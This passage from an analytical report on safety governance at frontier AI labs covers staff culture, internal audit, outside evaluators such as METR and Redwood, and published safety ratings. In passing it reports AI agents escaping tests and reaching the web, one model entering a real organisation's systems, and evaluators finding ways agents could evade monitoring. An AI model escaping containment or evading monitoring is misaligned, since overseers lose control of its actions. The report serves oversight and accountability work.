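| xAI | The company's framework | 2025 | The company's own statement | A possible survey of employees |

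The table can't support a ranking, because the accounts cover different subjects and several come from people who left unhappy.

### Whether people feel safe to speak

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a senior colleague. It doesn't protect anyone from having their work criticised.

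Suppose a team skipped a safety check before its last launch because it ran out of time, and nothing went wrong. The team leader suggests skipping it again. In a psychologically safe team, a new engineer will ask what the check was for without worrying that her colleagues will think she is slow or disloyal. In a team without psychological safety, she will assume that more experienced people have a reason for skipping it. An anonymous reporting line won't help much, since few people would file a report just to ask a question.

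After Coxon resigned, two Anthropic employees evidently felt able to say that their employer could not yet make safe what it was trying to build. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems.

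However, both are senior, and being alarmed is normal at Anthropic. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A junior researcher would need more courage to argue that the danger is exaggerated, or that the launch her team has spent months on should stop. An assessor should look for dissent from what the lab's leaders believe.

The number of mistakes people report can also be misleading. In a study of hospital wards, Edmondson found that better-led teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. If reported mistakes rise, a lab should find out whether staff are making more of them before it blames anyone.

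### When a skipped check becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' rubber seals that the design did not allow for. But the shuttles kept coming back, and engineers and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Nobody had to knowingly break a rule, because the group's idea of what was normal had changed.

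A skipped safety check can become normal in the same way. Suppose the check would find a serious fault before one launch in 50. A team that skipped it ten times would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of not missing any serious faults. By then, newer members may never have seen anyone run the check. The team could prevent this by running every skipped check after the launch and recording what it finds. Skipping the same check twice in a row should require permission from outside the team.

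A failure to pass on news between teams explains the case of OpenAI's escaped agents better than normalisation does, though normalisation remains possible. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only at an audit in July. Staff had tried to close off the access, which counts against normalisation. Messages from June in which engineers treated new escapes as routine would change that judgement.

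The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms fit Vaughan's account better. People who see many false alarms learn to expect the next alarm to be false too. A lab can still drop a check for good reasons, as long as someone records and signs those reasons before the next launch.

### Studies of ethics and safety staff

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied people with similar jobs at ordinary technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. They had contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice.

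The ethics workers said colleagues were friendly and willing to help. But product launches came first, the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They lacked the authority to decide, so they had to persuade people. They also took a personal risk when they raised problems, and the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

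*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Awareness of responsible AI had grown, and more companies had created jobs dedicated to it. Yet more than 120 of the papers mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

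That figure is a share of papers, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. People who agree to an interview may also be more frustrated than their colleagues. But most of the people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, so they have little reason to exaggerate complaints about the industry.

These findings carry over to frontier labs unevenly:

| Finding | Does it hold at frontier labs? |
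|---|---|
| Launches come before ethics work | Sometimes. OpenAI planned the GPT-4o launch party before testing began, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra. |
| The work is hard to measure | Yes for most alignment research, less so for finding jailbreaks. |
| Reorganisations disrupt it | Yes at OpenAI, which dissolved its superalignment team within a year. |
| Staff who do it have little authority | It varies. Anthropic's RSO approves deployments, while OpenAI's SAG only advises. |

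Frontier safety researchers probably also have more bargaining power than the staff in the earlier studies. A frontier alignment researcher may have skills that the lab needs for its next model, while many of those studies concern fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions, often in products that other teams build. *Organization Matters* (2025) studies red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses and whose work is closer to frontier safety research. Like the earlier studies, it finds that resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities affect how well they can do this work.

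Sympathy from colleagues is a poor measure of a lab's norms, so an assessor should ask what a product team gave up the last time a safety colleague asked for help.

### Belief in the mission

Rules never cover everything, and staff who think a rule is pointless can often get around it. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, a 2023 forum essay, predicts that employees who don't believe in the danger will try to evade safety procedures or satisfy them only on paper. If the lab pauses, they may leave for one that hasn't. Someone who believes in the danger is more likely to follow up a strange result that no test was designed to find. Leaders' beliefs matter too. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos Preview from general release although its RSP did not require this.

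The same belief can justify racing. A lab may conclude that it should stay ahead if it thinks that AI could be catastrophic, that rivals will build it anyway, and that it is more careful than they are. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises standards for the whole industry, and he argues that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He may be right, but by this reasoning new evidence of danger is another reason to keep building.

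Much depends on whether rivals copy the careful company. Altman quickly promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. But Anthropic dropped its general commitment to stop partly because rivals might carry on, so rivals also influence the careful company. A lab that relies on rivals copying it should write down what would show that this strategy had failed, such as no major rival adopting a burdensome safeguard within a year of the lab doing so.

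A strong mission can also make doubt feel disloyal. If colleagues think the world's safety depends on the company winning, an engineer who wants to slow down appears to be helping a more reckless rival. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the three items Amodei agreed the company could have handled better. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's essay for Brookings, mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical.

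There is little direct evidence on how common this pressure is. A lab can guard against it by hiring some people who take the danger seriously but doubt that racing is the answer, and asking them to criticise its risk assessments. Their colleagues can then see the criticism as part of the job.

### Pressure from below

Staff can also push back together or in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the number of decisions changed after a challenge is the most informative measure of control, and it is a good test for staff challenges too.

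Employees have the most power when they are hard to replace. The Brookings essay quotes an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number has since grown. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after staff threatened to leave in large numbers. Staff used their power to restore him, but that doesn't show they would use it to stop a launch.

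Refusing to work on a project has succeeded at least once. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. In 2026, Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work.

Open letters have had less effect on the pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter was therefore only partly pressure from rank-and-file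 staff, and it contained no requests to employers.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The letter is hard to connect to any company decision. OpenAI paused some training in August, but to secure its systems after the Hugging Face breach. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan.

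Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, one of two Anthropic researchers to resign publicly that year. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026) reports that he wrote "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but gave no specifics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* adds that he saw the same pressure in himself and in society, and felt he had achieved what he wanted at the company. Two weeks after he left, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker version. Nobody can tell from his letter whether this had anything to do with his departure, and there is no sign that the letter changed a decision.

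Coxon wrote more directly that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within a week, on 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access.

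The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei instead cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face breach, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made a similar call in early June. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published more than what he decided. Dated drafts of the essay, or records of when Anthropic began negotiating with evaluators, could settle this.

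Even if Coxon prompted the new access, that access did not address his main complaint. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that Amodei's essay shared Coxon's diagnosis but committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders check its work, not to slowing down on its own. Anthropic did delay a training run in November, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

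Staff seem to succeed most easily when they ask for something specific that their employer can readily grant. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms, and Google agreed not to enforce its lifetime ban against people who leave. Slowing down is much harder for a lab to grant, and an employee who resigns over it can no longer argue from inside. Staff may also lose bargaining power as AI systems do more of the research, because a lab can more easily continue without people who refuse to take part.

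### What fast growth does

Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Even if nobody had left, newcomers would outnumber the 2024 staff by more than four to one, so most newcomers learn how things are done from people who arrived only slightly earlier. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #161 Part 1* that OpenAI, which is also growing fast, planned in March 2026 to double its workforce.

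A lab's success also changes who applies. Suppose its interview passes 90% of the candidates who sincerely care about safety and 50% of those who have only learned what to say. While the lab is small and obscure, 30 of every 100 applicants might be sincere. The interview would pass 27 of them and 35 of the other 70, so 44% of recruits would be sincere. Once the lab is famous for making its staff rich, perhaps only 10 of every 100 applicants are sincere. The same interview then passes 9 of them and 45 of the other 90, and the sincere share of recruits falls to 17%.

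The 2023 forum essay advises founders to stay small until they have a sound culture and a plan for keeping it as they grow. As an example of a large organisation repairing its culture, it cites a hospital group in Iowa that reported far fewer serious safety events after about eight years of work. The essay is rightly cautious about those figures, and few people at a frontier lab would expect to have eight years to make such a repair.

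Leading labs are no longer small, but they can still choose how fast each team grows. A lab could let a team hire only while at least half of its members have been there for a year or more. The team could still double every year, though Anthropic as a whole has grown much faster. The lab should apply the limit first to teams that test models or approve launches, and write down those teams' most important habits while the people who remember the reasons for them still work there.

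## Testing whether the controls work

Once a lab has written down its rules and habits, someone can test whether they still work. The tester should check separately whether each control exists on paper, whether people follow it, and whether it changes the lab's decisions.

The sample clause in the section on safety policies bars anyone from widening access to a model until the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has signed a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

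| Question | What to look at | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist on paper? | The policy | No named person, or no deadline |
| Do people follow it? | The date of each signature, beside the date when access widened | Staff had access before the RSO signed |
| Does it change decisions? | Cases the RSO refused or sent back, and what the lab did next | The RSO signs every case within the hour |

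A lab can have a clear rule and a complete set of signatures even if the RSO never reads the cases. Teams that expect a refusal may fix their cases before submitting them, so a year without refusals doesn't prove that the RSO isn't reading them. The tester can compare early drafts with the final ones, or ask the RSO months later what settled a particular case.

### An internal audit unit

Many companies give this testing to an internal audit unit, which is independent of management and reports to the board. Banks, listed companies and public bodies routinely have one. At frontier labs, outsiders have mostly tested particular models or safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking governance across a whole company. The paper bases its proposed design on auditing standards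 and examples from other industries, and has no results from a lab that has tried it.

The unit's head would propose an annual audit plan for the board to approve. The auditors would work separately from the product teams and from the safety teams, which run many of the controls being tested. A lab would probably recruit some auditors from its own safety staff, since few other people understand the work. These recruits would need a waiting period before auditing anything they had helped to design. The board should also control the head's pay and dismissal. Otherwise the auditors would depend on the chief executive, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Even then, independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders, a problem Gomez and colleagues raise, citing earlier work by Jonas Schuett.

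The auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or the way the lab makes decisions:

| Subject | Example of a test | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Do the lab's evaluations detect dangerous capabilities? | Most direct evidence of danger | Expensive, and soonest out of date |
| Systems | Does monitoring raise alerts that staff can act on? | Tests controls in live use | Can't tell how dangerous the model is |
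| Governance | Did the right people approve a launch, with the right information? | Cheap, and valid for longest | Can miss technical failures |

An audit of governance alone can be badly misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known flaws it had left unpatched. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a lab to cover all three subjects over time. Their sample plan allots 100 days to evaluations of hacking ability, 100 to the classifiers that block misuse and 80 to incident response.

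Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year. That is slow for a lab that releases a major model roughly every 110 days, because three launches could pass between audits. Auditing everything more often would take up too much of the audited staff's time. The proposal keeps yearly audits for stable processes, adds follow-up audits after serious incidents, and allows quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

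How much an auditor can conclude depends on what she is allowed to see. She can learn from policies and organisation charts who is supposed to make decisions, and from written procedures whether a control could work as designed. She needs interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow it. For technical controls, she also needs logs, test results and sometimes the models themselves.

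Much of this material would be valuable to a thief, so the proposal suggests secure rooms from which nobody can copy anything, and limits on how long auditors may look and how many queries they may run. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, worked under similar limits when it examined the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models. If a lab refuses access altogether, the auditors should state that they can give only "limited assurance", the profession's term for a weaker conclusion.

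Internal auditors also have trouble convincing outsiders, who may never see their findings and may doubt that a company can judge itself fairly. Gomez and colleagues favour having an employee lead the audit unit, with outside specialists joining the most important audits. This arrangement helps with expertise and credibility, but it can't make a board act on the auditors' findings.

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not specify who does the assessment. In 2025, few labs had publicly promised an audit unit, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the 12 companies it assessed a score of zero on internal audit.

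### How many decisions to check

An auditor who can't check every decision has to take a sample. Suppose that 5% of a lab's access approvals broke the rule that two people must sign. If the auditor checks 20 approvals at random, the chance that all of them followed the rule is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the auditor has about a 64% chance of finding at least one breach.

| Approvals checked | Chance of finding at least one breach |
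|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

If she checks 59 and finds no breaches, she can say that a breach rate of 5% or more is unlikely, but not that the lab never broke the rule. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 59 would contain no breaches about 55% of the time (0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55).

The calculation assumes that the lab made many more decisions than she checks. With only 40 approvals, two of them breaches, a sample of 20 would include at least one breach 76% of the time. She also has to draw approvals one by one from the whole list. If she instead reads every approval from a single week, she could easily miss a team that broke the rule in a different week.

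The assumption that she recognises every breach she sees is less realistic. A form with two signatures looks fine even if the second person signed without reading it. If she recognises only half of the breaches, her chance of finding at least one breach in a sample of 20 approvals falls to 40%, and she would have to check 119 approvals to raise it to 95%.

The most serious problem is an incomplete list of approvals, because a sample drawn from it can't include access that nobody approved. The auditor should start from the software's record of who gained access and look for the approval behind each entry. This would also uncover cases like Anthropic's unrestricted agents, which staff might never have entered in an approval log.

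Random sampling suits routine decisions that a lab makes hundreds of times. Launches of major models are few and important enough for the auditor to examine all of them.

### Three outside checks

The yearly outside review under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers only procedure. The reviewer could find that the Responsible Scaling Officer signed an assessment late, but would have no reason to object to a wrong assessment if it was signed on time. Anthropic promises in the policy to commission this review but doesn't promise to publish it.

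The RSP has a separate process for outside experts to judge the reasoning in a Risk Report. Anthropic must use it only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests such a review, or if the company has concluded that its models cross the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk.

Anthropic gives these reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days after that. By the time the reviewers get the report, the chief executive and the RSO have usually approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust begin theirs. That would be an improvement, because criticism is easier to act on while the report still needs someone's approval.

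METR has shown that a review of substance can find fault. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. A review limited to procedure would probably have passed that section.

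The timing was less good. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report came out. New reports are due every three to six months, so readers went without the reviews for a substantial part of the time this report was current.

Since October, METR has had much closer access to Anthropic. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. The employees still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

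The limit on architecture could matter a great deal if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes the permitted redactions as covering only "certain" architecture details, so the effect depends heavily on which details are withheld. According to NDTV, METR says its report will describe the scope of its access and other limits on its work, which should help readers judge how much these exclusions affected the evaluation.

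OpenAI's pilot was smaller. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several ways agents could have escaped monitoring or security limits. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

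| | Anthropic's procedural review | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About once a year | Continuing | Three weeks |
| Access | Not specified in the RSP | Close to that of risk assessment staff | Code, documents and some staff, under escort |
| What the public can read | Publication not promised | METR's own reports, with redactions it may dispute | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with redactions the assessors couldn't independently disclose |
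| What it can test | Whether staff followed the main procedures | Potentially all three questions | Whether one control works under attack |

The pilot had the narrowest scope, but it provides the strongest kind of evidence because the assessors tried to defeat the control. A lab could combine that method with an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic, where people stay for months and can check later whether a fix works.

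*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks outside audits on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. It judges that the industry had not got past the lowest level by January 2026, and recommends the second as a near-term goal for leading labs. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. METR's new access looks like a step towards it. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest level, and the paper says nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

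### Who chooses the assessor and controls the report

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that outside evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October, a week before it announced its arrangement with METR.

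Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. Its summer pilot seems to have fallen short of that standard, although METR and Redwood expect more openness in future.

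The labs fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. This is a reasonable worry, particularly because METR assesses several competing companies. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information. One measure under discussion would stop a person from working inside two labs at once, which seems fair. Another would have lab employees watch the evaluators, which could discourage staff from telling an evaluator anything their managers wouldn't like.

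Critics worry that labs may not invite back evaluators who offend them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

METR and Redwood's separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports this concern. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They then revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

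They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions of private information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. Their candour makes the report more believable, and it is also good evidence that relying on developers for access can affect what assessors write.

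A lab can reduce this pressure by settling the terms before an investigation starts. The assessor would keep control of the conclusions and tone, and the lab would get a fixed number of days to correct facts and propose redactions. If they disagreed about a redaction, a third party with clearance could decide. The lab should also send the unredacted report to its board, so management can't hide a finding by calling it a trade secret.

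Choosing the assessor is a harder problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI currently pick their own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the company's choice for formal reviews of its Risk Reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Donations fund METR, which also receives model access and computing credits from labs. A lab therefore can't cut off METR's salaries, but it could withdraw the access METR needs for its work.

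UA.News reports that Anthropic compared METR's role to that of inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, since bank inspectors work for a regulator and a bank can't dismiss them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods for people moving between labs and audit firms, and a body to audit the auditors. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

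### What the published ratings measure

Outsiders can consult two public ratings. One is the Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades.

| Company | Grade | Score |
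|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The letter grades make small differences look larger than they are. The index uses the American scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C left it only 0.02 short of its old grade. The wide gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is more informative, though xAI, for one, didn't answer the survey and may not have received credit for practices that outsiders couldn't see.

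*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored only companies' published promises, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices combined scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Labs could close much of the gap without new science, for example by appointing an executive responsible for risk. Several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since then, so the rankings are now mainly useful as history.

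Both ratings put Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the index's six areas covers safety frameworks under the same four headings as the 2025 study, and both ratings rely heavily on what companies publish. The study also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it.

Events in 2026 showed how much can be missing from public documents. The index, which ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then, OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test and reached the web, and at least one of Anthropic's models had entered a real organisation's systems during a test. Neither company told the public about its failure until July or later, so the experts graded both labs' testing without knowing what had happened.

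### Records to request

An assessor with inside access can ask for the records that these ratings lack. Gomez and colleagues suggest tests for several of the records below. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Decisions that the safety framework stopped or changed | The lab can't name one from the past year |
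| Full minutes of the board and safety committees | A launch went ahead while a safety objection was still open |
| The software's log of who gained access, with the approvals | Access without an approval, or an approval dated afterwards |
| Digital fingerprints of the model tested and the model released | They don't match |
| Incidents and near misses | The same cause returns after the lab marked it as fixed |
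| Audit findings, each with an owner and a due date | The due dates keep moving |
| An outside assessor's requests, and each draft of the report | Important data came late, or the conclusions softened after the lab commented |

Any of these signs may have an innocent explanation. For example, the fingerprints would differ if a lab repaired a fault in a model after testing it. The lab should then be able to show who decided that the earlier test results still applied, and why.
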